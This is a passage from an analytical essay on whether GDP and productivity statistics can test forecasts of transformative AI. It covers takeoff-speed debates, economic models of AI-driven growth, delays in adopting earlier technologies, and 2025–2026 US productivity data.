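The disagreement therefore comes down to whether AI that is useful across the economy will exist long enough for firms to adopt it before much more powerful AI arrives. Christiano thinks it will, Yudkowsky thinks it won't, and Kokotajlo considers both possible.

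Even if Christiano is right, the warning may be short. The post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* notes that AI can be a fast-growing part of the economy for years before it is large enough to affect the total. A reply, apparently by Christiano, uses a simple model in which total output is AI output plus human output. If human output is constant and AI output triples every year, total output first doubles within a year when AI output rises from 100% to 300% of human output. In the four years before that, total output grows by about 2%, 7%, 20% and 50%, which together almost double it. Ordinary growth in human output would supply the rest, so the takeoff is just slow enough to meet the criterion. If AI output quadruples every year instead, total output rises by only about half in the four years before the first one-year doubling, so the takeoff is fast.

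In the tripling model, ordinary growth in 2026 is strong evidence against a doubling of output in 2029, because AI should already be adding 7%. It is little evidence about a doubling in 2031, because AI would be adding less than 1% in 2026. The reply's writer had raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40% or 50%, with most of that probability on scenarios close to the boundary. He expected slower growth than the model predicts, because people and AI complement each other and capital takes time to build.

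### What has happened since

Some of Christiano's predictions look good. In 2021 he considered coding assistants still useless, and he expected poor ones, then slightly better ones, and so on until they made programming much faster. Redwood Research now reports that AI can often complete very large software tasks when the results are easy to check. Before that, people bought and used many weaker coding tools. Business spending on equipment has also surged before any break in economic growth, as he predicted.

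But investment doesn't distinguish well between the two views. Yudkowsky conceded in the debate that such spending could add hundreds of billions of dollars a year to world output, which is less than 1% of the total. Investors may also spend in the hope of future profits, even if few firms use AI today. Revenue from customers is better evidence of adoption. According to the reply with the tripling model, AI revenue before transformative AI is probably the biggest question, since tens of trillions of dollars a year would make a slow takeoff very likely, while tens or hundreds of billions would leave the matter open.

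The use of AI inside AI companies favors Kokotajlo's order of events. Planned Obsolescence says these companies are already trying to automate as much of their own research as they can. Very few people work in AI research, so AI could speed it up greatly while doing only a tiny part of the world's work. The reply likewise argues that if half of all AI labor went into AI research, progress would speed up significantly once AI did the work of millions of people, long before it did the work of billions. Faster research then brings more powerful systems sooner, perhaps before firms elsewhere have adopted the current ones. In such a scenario, described by Kokotajlo, the products that raise growth above 3% are by then several generations behind the best AI.

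Ordinary growth so far is consistent with both sides' views. The reply gives the 2030s as the most likely time for transformative AI, so its forecast did not require output to accelerate by 2026 either.

### The chain from capability to statistics

A claim about AI capabilities predicts a break in growth only through a chain of events. AI becomes able to do the work, firms adopt it, adoption raises total output, and official statistics record the increase. If no break appears, at least one of these steps has not happened yet, but the growth figures don't show which.

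Each link can fail separately. Capability can fall short because AI systems still learn poorly on the job, as Cotra mentions. Adoption can stall even when the technology works. Yudkowsky observes that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, and that bureaucracy takes up the rest of the time. Widespread use may not raise output. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), an essay from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, cites evidence that better video games led young men to work less, and suggests that AI entertainment could have a similar effect. Finally, national statistics may miss a real gain, as Turner expects.

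Even if AI reaches the stated capability on time, a growth break will appear in the data by the deadline only if AI is adopted, output rises and the statistics record the rise accurately. If each of these steps has an 80% chance of happening by the deadline, given the step before, the break appears only 51% of the time. Growth data are therefore most useful for testing claims about growth itself. For a claim about what AI can do, a direct test of AI systems is usually better evidence than GDP, because the result doesn't depend on those later steps.

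The table applies this to a single observation, no growth break by the end of 2028.

| Claim | Would no break by the end of 2028 be surprising? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff is slow by Christiano's criterion, and world output first doubles within a year in 2031 | Very | Output must double over 2027–30. After two years at 3%, it would have to grow 37% a year in 2029 and 2030. |
| AI can do most cognitive work by the end of 2028 | Slightly | Earlier systems should already help many firms, but adoption may take years. |
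| AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2028 | Hardly | The work happens in a few companies and is a tiny part of the economy. |
| The point of no return comes by the end of 2028 | Hardly | It may come before AI is cheap enough, or widespread enough, to speed up growth. |

Only the claim in the top row is mainly about output, and it is the only one that a negative result would seriously weaken. A forecaster who makes one of the other claims should say in advance how long adoption will take, because otherwise no growth figure can count against the forecast.

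### Kurzweil's predictions

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made one of the few predictions old enough to check. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he argued that technical progress would keep accelerating and that incomes would therefore grow faster and faster. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the book contains no growth forecast of his own. The foundation relies on a January 2001 essay in which Kurzweil wrote that the economy could safely grow more than 3.5% a year. He left that paragraph out of later reprints. The foundation treats it as a forecast that growth would reach at least 3.5% from about 2002, which is a somewhat stronger claim than that the economy could grow that fast.

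Between 2002 and 2024, growth in the United States passed 3.5% only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil had also written that recessions were likely to be shallow and short, and about seven years later the country entered its deepest recession since the Great Depression. The economist Arnold Kling, writing about Kurzweil's ideas some two decades ago, imagined a future in which output per person grew more than fivefold by 2025. That would have taken growth of about 8% a year, but output per person less than doubled.

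In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil acknowledges that measured productivity growth has slowed since the 1990s, but he blames the statistics rather than his view of technology, and he still expects AGI on roughly his original schedule. A smartphone is hundreds of thousands of times more powerful than the computer his university bought for $3.1 million in 1963, yet it adds only a few hundred dollars to GDP. Social media earned about $36 billion from advertising in the United States in 2019, while he values users' time on it at more than $1 trillion.

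That second figure is too small to make the growth prediction correct. United States GDP was about $21 trillion in 2019, so an extra trillion would have raised it by about 5%. That is about 0.3 percentage points a year over the fifteen years since Facebook began in 2004, too little to raise growth from 2% to 3.5%. Other free products would add more, but for Kurzweil to be right, unrecorded value would have to be several times as large and keep growing.

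Like Turner's view, his defense means that future growth figures can neither confirm nor refute his theory. The foundation adds that benefits outside GDP would not pay for government debt, since governments can tax only recorded transactions.

Elon Musk has since made a bolder forecast of double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months, and possibly triple-digit growth within about five years. The foundation quoted him in January 2026, so the first part falls due around the middle of 2027. Even the 4.3% quarter of 2026 was far below 10%. An OpenAI employee who writes under the name Roon expects growth above 5% in 2027. This is harder to test, because the foundation fitted a simple statistical model to growth since late 2020 and found that a single quarter at 10% would fall well outside the normal range, while a quarter at 5% would not. A full year above 5% would be stronger evidence than one such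 quarter, but a clear test needs a figure that the economy rarely reaches without AI.

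## Working out what growth should look like before a break

Elon Musk's forecast gives a growth rate and a deadline, but no figures for the years in between. Anyone checking growth data in 2026 or 2027 needs such figures for comparison. Economic models of AI and the record of earlier technologies can both provide them.

### A model with three futures

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes how the American economy could develop to 2030 under three sets of assumptions, labelled modest, substantial and extreme change. It assigns no probabilities to these scenarios. Charles Jones, one of the five authors, is the growth economist behind the weak-link argument. The paper's publisher, the Anthropic Institute, has a commercial interest in the subject because Anthropic develops the AI model Claude. Korinek and colleagues write that the views are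 their own.

Their model treats work as a large number of tasks, such as reviewing a contract. Let $m$ be the share of human work, weighted by pay, that consists of tasks AI can affect. Let $d$ be the fraction of those tasks that people actually do with AI, and let $a$ be the gain each time, measured as the fall in cost in logarithms. The product $md$ is then the share of all human work that involves AI. To a first approximation, AI raises TFP by

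$$\Delta \ln \text{TFP} \approx s_L \times m \times d \times a$$

where $s_L$ is the labor share, 60% at the start. In the substantial scenario, AI can affect 30% of work by 2030, people use it 40% of the time, and the gain is 0.45. TFP is therefore about 3% higher than it would be without AI (0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032).

All three scenarios start from the same values in mid-2026. Records of how people use Claude suggest that AI can affect 14% of work. People use it for 10% of that work, or 1.4% of all work. The assumed gain is between 0.30 and 0.45, so under the formula TFP is only 0.25% to 0.38% higher than it would be without AI. Spread over the two and a half years since the start of 2024, that is at most 0.15 percentage points a year. Productivity data for 2026 should therefore look ordinary even if the extreme scenario is right.

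AI can help a worker do a task (augmentation) or do the task alone (automation). Both raise TFP by the same amount, but automation adds more to output because it moves work from labor to capital. Firms then want more computers and data centers, and this additional capital increases output. In the extreme scenario, AI automates 90% of the work it affects and creates no new tasks for people. By 2030, TFP is 13% higher than it would be without AI, but GDP is 32% higher because the capital stock is more than 50% larger.

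| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Automated part of that work | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Korinek and colleagues emphasize that almost all of the divergence comes after 2027. Both $m$ and $d$ follow S-shaped curves that start low, so their product is very small at first and even rapid increases matter little. The next table applies their curves and equations to each calendar year. The table assumes that displaced workers find new jobs at once, which makes growth too high in the extreme scenario, at 19% for 2029 compared with the published 15.4%.

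| GDP growth during the year | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Substantial | 2.7% | 3.3% | 4.3% | 5.6% |
| Extreme | 3.8% | 7.1% | 13% | 19% |

The scenarios' growth figures for 2026 are too close together for one year's data to tell them apart. In 2027, growth in the extreme scenario would be about 6% even after a reduction for slow job searches, well above the 4.7% that the United States reached in 1999, the best year of the dot-com boom. Anyone who expects the extreme scenario on this schedule should therefore expect to see it in the 2027 growth figures, even though the levels of GDP diverge mostly after that year. The substantial scenario takes longer to recognize because its growth is only one percentage point above the modest scenario's in 2027 and two points above it in 2028.

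Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects on the labor market so far as relatively muted, even though AI use has grown a lot. They think this fits both a future in which the effects stay small and the very beginning of an extreme one. They write that nobody can yet rule out any of the three scenarios.

If the prediction for 2027 fails, that would be stronger evidence against the model's timing than against its mechanism, because Korinek and colleagues assumed the values for 2030. Stretching the same curves to 2033 would keep growth ordinary for longer. Growth also depends on how quickly capital can be built. If the supply of capital responds only a third as strongly to higher returns, GDP in the extreme scenario ends up 21% higher than without AI instead of 32%. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics and gives AI research very little effect on growth. Even in the extreme scenario,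 the economy's stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger by 2030, because research still depends on physical work and new ideas do not automate further tasks. Korinek and colleagues think the model probably understates this effect.

### Models in which growth feeds on itself

*GATE* (2025), a model from the research organization Epoch AI, describes a feedback loop between AI development and economic growth. Investment in chips, data centers and research increases the supply of computing power, adjusted for better algorithms. More computing power allows AI to do a larger share of tasks, and to do each on a larger scale. Output rises, and part of the additional output pays for more AI. The model includes costs of expanding quickly and limits such as energy. An imaginary planner, who by default foresees the effects of AI, decides how much to invest.

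In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, a draft survey, Cunningham (2025) reports that world output grows 30% a year by 2035 at the default settings. Growth also rises sharply long before AI can do everything. Cunningham quotes one passage in which growth exceeds 20% when AI has automated only 30% of useful tasks, and another in which growth is 12% at 40% automation, presumably with more cautious settings. In either case, growth tests would detect the change while people still did most tasks.

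GATE's dates deserve less trust than this general pattern. The model's planner would have invested about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, roughly a fifth of world output, but real investors spent a small fraction of that, so the economy diverged from the model at the start. Ege Erdil, the lead author, does not expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years. Someone who accepts GATE's mechanism should look for a huge rise in investment, followed by faster growth.

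In other models, the feedback runs through research. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) gives a standard equation for it:

$$\dot{A} = A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is the quality of AI software, $\dot{A}$ is its rate of increase and $E$ is the amount of research labor. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much additional labor speeds up research, and $\beta$ measures how fast new ideas get harder to find. $E$ can grow only slowly while people do the research, but once AI does it, better software also increases $E$.

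If $E$ is proportional to $A$, the growth rate of $A$ is proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. When $\lambda$ is below $\beta$, each improvement makes the next one slower and growth fades. When $\lambda$ is above $\beta$, growth keeps accelerating, and in the equation $A$ becomes infinite at a finite date. With $T$ years left until that date, the growth rate is

$$g_A = \frac{1}{(\lambda-\beta)\,T}$$

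For example, if $\lambda - \beta$ is 0.5, software quality grows at a rate of 20% a year when ten years remain, 40% when five remain and 200% when one remains. GDP may show little of this acceleration if most of the improvement stays inside a few AI companies.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, add two kinds of feedback. Progress in one area of research helps other areas, and higher output funds more research of every kind. Growth explodes if the two together are strong enough to overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation fitted to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and automating 5% of other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads through the remaining tasks fast enough.

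The six years begin when AI has taken over software research. If that happens at the end of 2028, which Redwood Research considers a little less than 30% likely, the simulated singularity arrives by the end of 2034. Ordinary growth in 2026 would be almost no evidence against this forecast.

The feedback may be weaker than these models assume. Doubling the number of researchers helps only if they can divide the work, do the parts at the same time and combine the results. Standard models assume that each doubling speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many researchers there already are. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* rejects this assumption as implausible, though its author still thinks that automated research will probably cause an explosion. It is also unsettled whether the feedback is strong enough to make acceleration self-sustaining.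 *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists an empirical estimate of this condition, with economic feedback taken into account, as future work.

A slow change can also cause a break when it crosses a threshold. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which robots could do any human work but cost too much to be worth building. As capital accumulates, wages rise, and eventually a robot becomes a better investment than another ordinary machine. If capital earns a third of income, this happens when capital per worker exceeds half the cost of a robot that replaces one worker.

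Suppose that capital per worker is $250,000 and such a robot costs $1 million (both figures are invented). At 2% growth, capital per worker takes 35 years to reach the threshold of $500,000. If robots also get 20% cheaper every year, the threshold falls, and capital per worker reaches it in about three years. In both cases nobody builds the robots before then, so they have no effect on output, wages or the labor share. A forecaster could see the change coming from the price of robots, but not from GDP. Trammell and Korinek conclude that rapid growth is likely at some point "whether or not economic data suggest that it is imminent."

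### Models in which the remaining tasks hold growth back

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects no growth break from AI in the next decade. According to Cunningham, he starts from estimates that AI can affect 20% of American tasks and that firms will profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Automating these tasks saves an average of 27% in labor costs. He multiplies 4.6% by 27%, and then by a labor share of about 57%, to get a 0.71% increase in TFP over the decade, which adds 0.07 percentage points to growth each year. He lowers the estimate to less than 0.53% because the tasks that AI takes on later will be harder to learn.

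Korinek and colleagues use essentially the same formula with larger numbers. Their "substantial" scenario has AI involved in 12% of human work by 2030, with a much larger saving. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how much work AI will do and how soon. No growth test could detect an extra 0.07 percentage points a year, but a lasting increase of a full point would be strong evidence that Acemoglu's numbers are too low.

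Weak links can keep growth slow even if AI eventually does nearly everything. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones developed models of this effect, in which tasks are complements. In a simple version, machines are free and unlimited, and workers whose tasks AI takes over move to the tasks that remain. Output is then

$$Y = L\,(1-b)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

where $L$ is labor, $b$ is the share of tasks that AI has automated and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Real machines cost money, so the table shows upper limits.

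| Share of tasks automated | Output, elasticity 0.5 | Output, elasticity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 4 | 2.4 |
| 90% | 100 | 18 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 316 |

The gain at 50% automation is larger than the 19% in Jones's illustration because here displaced workers move to other tasks. With an elasticity of 0.5, the value Korinek and colleagues also use, going from 90% to 99% automation multiplies output by 100, as much as going from zero to 90%.

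In this model, growth depends on how quickly the remaining human tasks are automated. Automating 1% of them every year gives steady growth of 2%, so a century of continuous automation can look like the American growth record. Automating 10% of them every year gives growth of 23%. If AI quickly takes over office work and then makes little progress on the rest, growth rises for some years and then falls back. If the last few tasks stay hard for AI and are then all automated at once, most of the gain comes in a late jump. A forecaster who uses this model therefore has to predict which tasks will be hard for AI, and for how long.

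Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, suggest why some tasks might resist automation for a long time. AI needs data about a task to learn it, and the economy produces that data only by doing the task. Sectors with plenty of data automate first, produce more and so generate more data. A small group of closely related sectors can become fully automated while people still do most of the work elsewhere. With a fixed amount of capital, full automation takes a very long time, because people go on doing a long tail of tasks. But when capital can accumulate, growth explodes within a finite time, even if tasks are strong complements. Unlike in Nordhaus's model, this does not require capital and labor to be gross substitutes from the start. On this path, total output could look ordinary for years while data from the first sectors to automate already looked unusual.

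### How long earlier technologies took

Transformative AI is defined by comparison with the Industrial Revolution, but people living through that revolution would have had trouble seeing it in growth statistics. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimated that British output grew about 0.7% a year from 1700 to 1760 and no faster over the next two decades. Growth then rose to about 1.4% a year from 1780 to 1801 and 1.9% from 1801 to 1831. Part of the increase came from faster population growth, so growth in output per person rose even less.

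The technologies most often compared with AI all took decades to raise productivity noticeably:

| Technology | Starting point | Main productivity gains | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | James Watt's patent, 1769 | After 1850 | About 80 years |
| Electricity | Thomas Edison's first power stations, 1882 | 1920s | About 40 years |
| Computers | First commercial microprocessor, 1971 | From about 1996 | About 25 years |

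The length of these delays depends on the starting date chosen, since steam engines pumped water out of mines long before Watt and large computers existed in the 1940s. Other estimates are somewhat shorter. Aghion and Simon Bunel, whose forecast Cunningham summarizes, put the delay for electricity at about 30 years. Goldman Sachs assumes that productivity booms begin about 20 years after a breakthrough, when around half of businesses have adopted it.

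Whether a growth test would have failed at the time depends on the claim being tested. Suppose someone in 1790 had predicted that steam would transform the British economy by 1800. Ordinary growth was evidence against that prediction, which was wrong. But the same evidence would also have counted against the true claim that engineers had already invented a machine capable of transforming the economy. The same distinction applies to the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Someone could have correctly inferred that productivity would not surge by 1990, but anyone who inferred that computers would never raise productivity would have been wrong within ten years.

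A test that requires growth of 20% would have missed electricity, computers and the British Industrial Revolution. Aghion and Bunel estimate that AI would add 1.3 percentage points to annual growth if it did as much for productivity as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, and 0.8 points if it repeated the American computer boom.

We don't know how far these delays apply to AI. Firms had to rebuild factories to make good use of electric motors, whereas AI runs on computers and networks they already have. Adoption has also been fast. Korinek and colleagues cite a Census Bureau survey in which 18% of American firms, accounting for 32% of employment, used AI by late 2025. But most of these firms use it for only a few tasks, and the J-curve could hide the early gains. AI might also shorten its own delay, since a system that can do the work of engineers and managers could help firms reorganize.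 If the delay began with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, the productivity gains would come in 2027 if it lasts five years and around 2047 if it lasts 25.

### Growth history as a reason to expect acceleration

A longer stretch of history can support the opposite conclusion, that explosive growth is on its way. The larger the world economy has become, the faster it has tended to grow. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted two thousand years of population figures to a curve whose growth rate rises with population size. The curve reached infinity in November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

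In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, written for Open Philanthropy, Roodman (2020) applied the idea to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He added random shocks, so his model produces a range of possible histories rather than a single curve. In the fitted model, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years on either side. The model gives a probability of 1 in $10^{69}$ that this never happens, but that figure assumes the form of the model is right, and Roodman himself regards infinite output as impossible. In his technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, he contrasts this approach with the reasonable expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less.

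The post *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* uses the result to forecast transformative AI. On the median path, world output doubles between about 2037 and 2040, so transformative AI in Cotra's sense arrives around 2037. The post uses the spread of paths to estimate a chance of roughly 10% by 2027 and 20% by 2030, and warns against taking any of these numbers seriously.

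Recent growth fits the model badly. Roodman's simplest curve, which has no random shocks, reaches $500 trillion ten years before 2047 and $30.7 quadrillion one year before. These two figures imply that the annual growth rate is 1.79 divided by the number of years left before the explosion. The curve therefore requires growth of 6.4% in 2019 and 8.5% in 2026. World output actually doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is 3.7% a year. By the same formula, an economy that grows 3% a year has about 60 years left. As the forum post points out, the model's predicted date has moved back repeatedly in recent decades because growth kept falling short.

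Roodman also tested the model on past data, which amounts to running a growth test before the Industrial Revolution. He fitted it to data up to 1700 and simulated many possible paths to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of them. When he added the 1820 figure and repeated the exercise, output in 1870 was again surprisingly high, and so was output in 1913. The four results since 1990 were all surprisingly low.

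Even a model with built-in acceleration underestimated the Industrial Revolution, and it kept underestimating growth after the acceleration had begun. An ordinary trend would have done worse. This is a good reason not to treat 2% or 3% growth as fixed, and it makes a growth break this century more plausible than the past hundred years alone would suggest. But the model has been wrong about timing in both directions, so its record gives no good reason to prefer 2047 to 2080.

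### Allowing for more than one path

Most forecasters cannot be sure which of these models is right, which limits how much they can learn from any result. As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone claims that American growth will reach 15% in 2029, and considers a gradual path like the extreme scenario and a late jump equally likely. Ordinary growth in 2027 might have a probability of 5% on the gradual path and 90% on the late jump, which averages 47.5%. If the claim is false, the probability might be 95%. The likelihood ratio is then 0.5, so ordinary growth in 2027 halves the odds of the claim. For someone who believed only in the gradual path, the odds would fall by a factor of 19.

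Slow adoption can explain why powerful AI has not yet raised growth, but it also makes a jump to 15% growth within two years harder to believe. Steam, electricity and computers all took decades to spread. A forecaster who uses slow adoption to explain ordinary growth in 2027, but still gives some probability to a jump by 2029, must also explain why adoption would speed up so suddenly. One possible reason is that AI would by then have taken over the work of installing and improving itself.

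## Reading output and productivity growth

Growth tests usually begin with labor productivity, because total output also rises when people work more hours. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports the first official estimate for the American nonfarm business sector. Labor productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, as output rose 3.7% and hours worked rose 0.1%. Over four quarters, productivity grew 2.1%.

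US output per hour has grown 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019. It is therefore about 5% higher than it would have been at the old rate. But 2.2% is close to the average since 1947, which is 2.1% according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs, Second Quarter 2026, Revised* (2026), and below the roughly 3% a year of the 1995–2004 computer boom. Whether recent growth counts as an acceleration depends on whether the baseline is 2007–2019 or the whole postwar period.

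The 3.6% estimate of productivity growth will probably change when the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its revision, due on December 8, 2026. After the first estimate, government statisticians raised their estimate of GDP growth in the same quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%. If the whole increase came from nonfarm businesses, which produce about three quarters of GDP, the productivity growth estimate would rise to nearly 5% for the quarter and about 2.4% for the year.

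Total output looks just as ordinary over a full year. McBride (2026) reports in *Economic Weekly December 4, 2026* that GDP grew at annual rates of 2.5%, 2.2% and 4.3% in the first three quarters of 2026. The rate was only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026), so GDP grew 2.3% over the four quarters. McBride cites early estimates of a little over 2% for the fourth quarter, which would bring growth during 2026 to about 2.7%. That matches the substantial scenario of Korinek and colleagues, but it is only half a point above the 2.2% in their modest scenario, a difference well within the usual variation.

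### Total factor productivity

Total factor productivity (TFP) rises when businesses use labor and capital better, while labor productivity also rises when workers get more equipment. FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database, gives annual labor productivity growth as of March 2026 in its *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* series and TFP growth in a matching series.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
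|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labor productivity | 2.0% | −1.6% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| TFP | 3.9% | −1.1% | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.8% |

TFP grew 1.0% a year from 2019 to 2025, up from 0.6% a year from 2007 to 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026). In 1995–2004 it grew more than 1.5% a year. It slowed in both 2024 and 2025, while AI use was spreading. Of the 2.2% growth in labor productivity in 2025, TFP supplied 0.8 percentage points, additional capital per hour 0.9 and a more skilled workforce 0.4. (The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

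The table also shows how much the starting year matters. Labor productivity grew 2.5% a year from 2022 to 2025, but only about 1.5% a year from 2021 to 2025, the same as before the pandemic. Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023 and finds growth of 2.7% a year from then until the third quarter of 2025. That period starts just after the release of ChatGPT, but also just after a year in which productivity fell, so some of the growth was a rebound.

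### Whether AI explains the rise

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times in February 2026 that AI's effect on productivity had become visible. He estimated that American productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, almost twice the 1.4% average of the previous decade. He wrote that companies were moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase" in which earlier efforts start to produce results. His evidence, according to Fortune, was that the government had just cut its figure for jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while GDP appeared to be growing at an annual rate of 3.7% in the fourth quarter. Such strong output growth with so few additional workers implied a surge in productivity.

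Part of this evidence no longer holds. Fourth-quarter growth was 0.2%, and the shortfall lowers output at the end of 2025 by almost 0.9%. A 43-day government shutdown fell entirely within that quarter, so some of the shortfall was in government output and did not affect business productivity. Still, the Bureau's figure for productivity growth in 2025 was 2.2%, lower than in 2024. The Decoder points out that Brynjolfsson also has a commercial interest in the subject, since he co-founded an AI consulting firm.

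*AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, from the newsletter Geekway, describes a bet that productivity growth would average 1.8% in the 2020s. The man who made the bet deserves credit for predicting this in advance, and he will probably win. Even if productivity grows at its old rate of 1.5% from now until the end of 2029, the average for the decade will be about 2.0%. For the same reason, the bet is a poor test of whether AI is responsible for the growth.

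The effect of AI may be much smaller than the rise in productivity. Korinek and colleagues' formula implies that AI had raised TFP by 0.25% to 0.38% by mid-2026. Even with the extra capital that higher TFP attracts, this would account for only around a tenth of the 5% by which output per hour exceeds the old trend. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming reached a higher figure in a 2025 analysis for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. They asked workers how much time generative AI saved them, and calculated that it could have raised labor productivity by up to 1.3% since ChatGPT's release. That is an upper estimate because it assumes that workers use the time they save to produce more.

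#### Weak hiring and immigration

Output per hour can rise because labor is scarce. The Business Times' *US Q3 productivity growth unrevised* (2026) reports economists' view that the Trump administration's trade and immigration policies reduced the demand for and supply of workers. The labor force shrank by about a million people in the year to November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* (2026). Economists cite retirement and tighter immigration as possible reasons.

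When hiring is weak, workers have more buildings and machines to work with than they would otherwise have, which raises labor productivity. Hours in nonfarm business rose only 0.2% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. If they had risen 1% instead, with the same capital stock and a capital share of about 40%, labor productivity growth would have been about 0.3 percentage points lower. Weak hiring can explain a noticeable part of the rise in labor productivity without any contribution from AI. It can't explain a rise in TFP in the same way, because TFP is adjusted for capital per worker.

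If AI were causing the weak hiring by displacing many workers, unemployment would probably have risen, but it fell to 4.0% in November. The unemployment rate doesn't count displaced workers who have stopped looking for jobs, but the number of people outside the labor force who wanted a job also fell, by 547,000. One month of survey data is weak evidence, however, and firms may have replaced departing workers with AI without laying anyone off. AI may also have slowed hiring before it could do the work itself, because businesses were unsure how many people they would need while they invested heavily in AI, according to The Business Times.

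#### The business cycle, the pandemic and industry mix

When demand rises faster than firms can hire, they run their machines longer and work their staff harder. Measured TFP then rises even though technology has not improved, and falls when demand weakens. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a version of TFP that tries to remove this effect. A growth test should use it alongside the official series.

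When the pandemic hit in 2020, businesses laid off many younger and less educated workers, which made the remaining workforce more skilled on average. The Bureau's index of workforce skill rose 2.8% that year and fell 0.8% the next. From 2019 to 2025 it grew 0.5% a year, which looks normal, so the layoffs explain the jumps in productivity in 2020 and 2021 better than they explain its higher average growth since 2019. Lasting changes such as remote work and the many new businesses founded during the pandemic could explain more of that average, but their effects are hard to separate from AI's because they affected many of the same office jobs.

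Average productivity can also rise because work shifts toward industries with higher output per hour. Suppose half of all hours are in software, at $100 of output per hour, and half are in restaurants, at $40. The average is $70. If software's share of hours rises to 55%, the average becomes $73, an increase of 4.3%, even though output per hour hasn't changed in either industry.

#### Evidence from industries and firms

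These explanations predict gains in different places.

| Cause | Effect on TFP | Where productivity should rise |
|---|---|---|
| Workers use AI | Lasting rise | Within the industries and firms that use it most, and more as use grows |
| Firms buy more equipment | Little | Where they install the equipment |
| Workers become scarce | Little | Where hiring is hardest |
| Demand outruns hiring | Temporary rise | Where machines and staff work harder |
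| Productive industries grow | Possible rise in the total | Within no industry |

The faster productivity growth must be mainly in services, because manufacturing productivity grew only 0.3% in the third quarter of 2026 and 0.5% a year from late 2019 to the second quarter. Services are where one would expect language models to help, but they are also where output is hardest to measure.

Bick and colleagues found that industries whose workers reported saving more time with generative AI also tended to show faster productivity growth, relative to their pre-pandemic trends. We would expect this pattern if AI were responsible, but the comparison covers few industries, and those with the most AI use differ from the rest in other ways, including how easily their employees can work from home. A stronger test would check whether productivity in each industry accelerated when AI use there accelerated,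 and whether productivity had already been rising before then.

Evidence from firms is less favorable to a large effect so far. RIETI's *Perspectives from Around the World 236*, published by a Japanese economic research institute, describes a survey that measured AI's contribution in two ways. Firms estimated directly how much AI had raised their labor productivity, and they also reported how much it had changed their revenue and employment, which can be used to calculate the gain. The researchers think the two results differ probably because some output takes time to arrive and some quality improvements have not yet increased revenue. Managers may also overestimate what AI has done for them. Later revenue data could settle this. If the gains are real but late, the firms that reported large ones in 2025 should have unusually fast growth in revenue per worker in 2026 and 2027.

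Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't can overstate AI's effect, because well-run companies may adopt AI earlier and would have grown faster without it. Experiments that give AI to randomly chosen workers avoid this problem, but they usually measure a single task. Alex Imas explains in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that gains on a task may not add up to gains for a company, because the steps without AI can hold back the whole process and may even take longer if employees have to rework what the AI produces. He still expects reorganization, training and better tools to make the gains visible in aggregate data fairly soon.

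### Building AI and using it

GDP includes spending on AI long before anyone benefits from using it. A new data center counts as investment when the owner builds it, with the building recorded under structures and the servers under equipment. When a law firm pays for an AI subscription, the payment is a business expense, not final output, so it adds to GDP only if the law firm produces more. Subscriptions sold to consumers, governments or foreign customers do count as final output.

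GDP measures domestic production, so statisticians must remove imports from the spending total:

$$\text{GDP} = C + I + G + X - M$$

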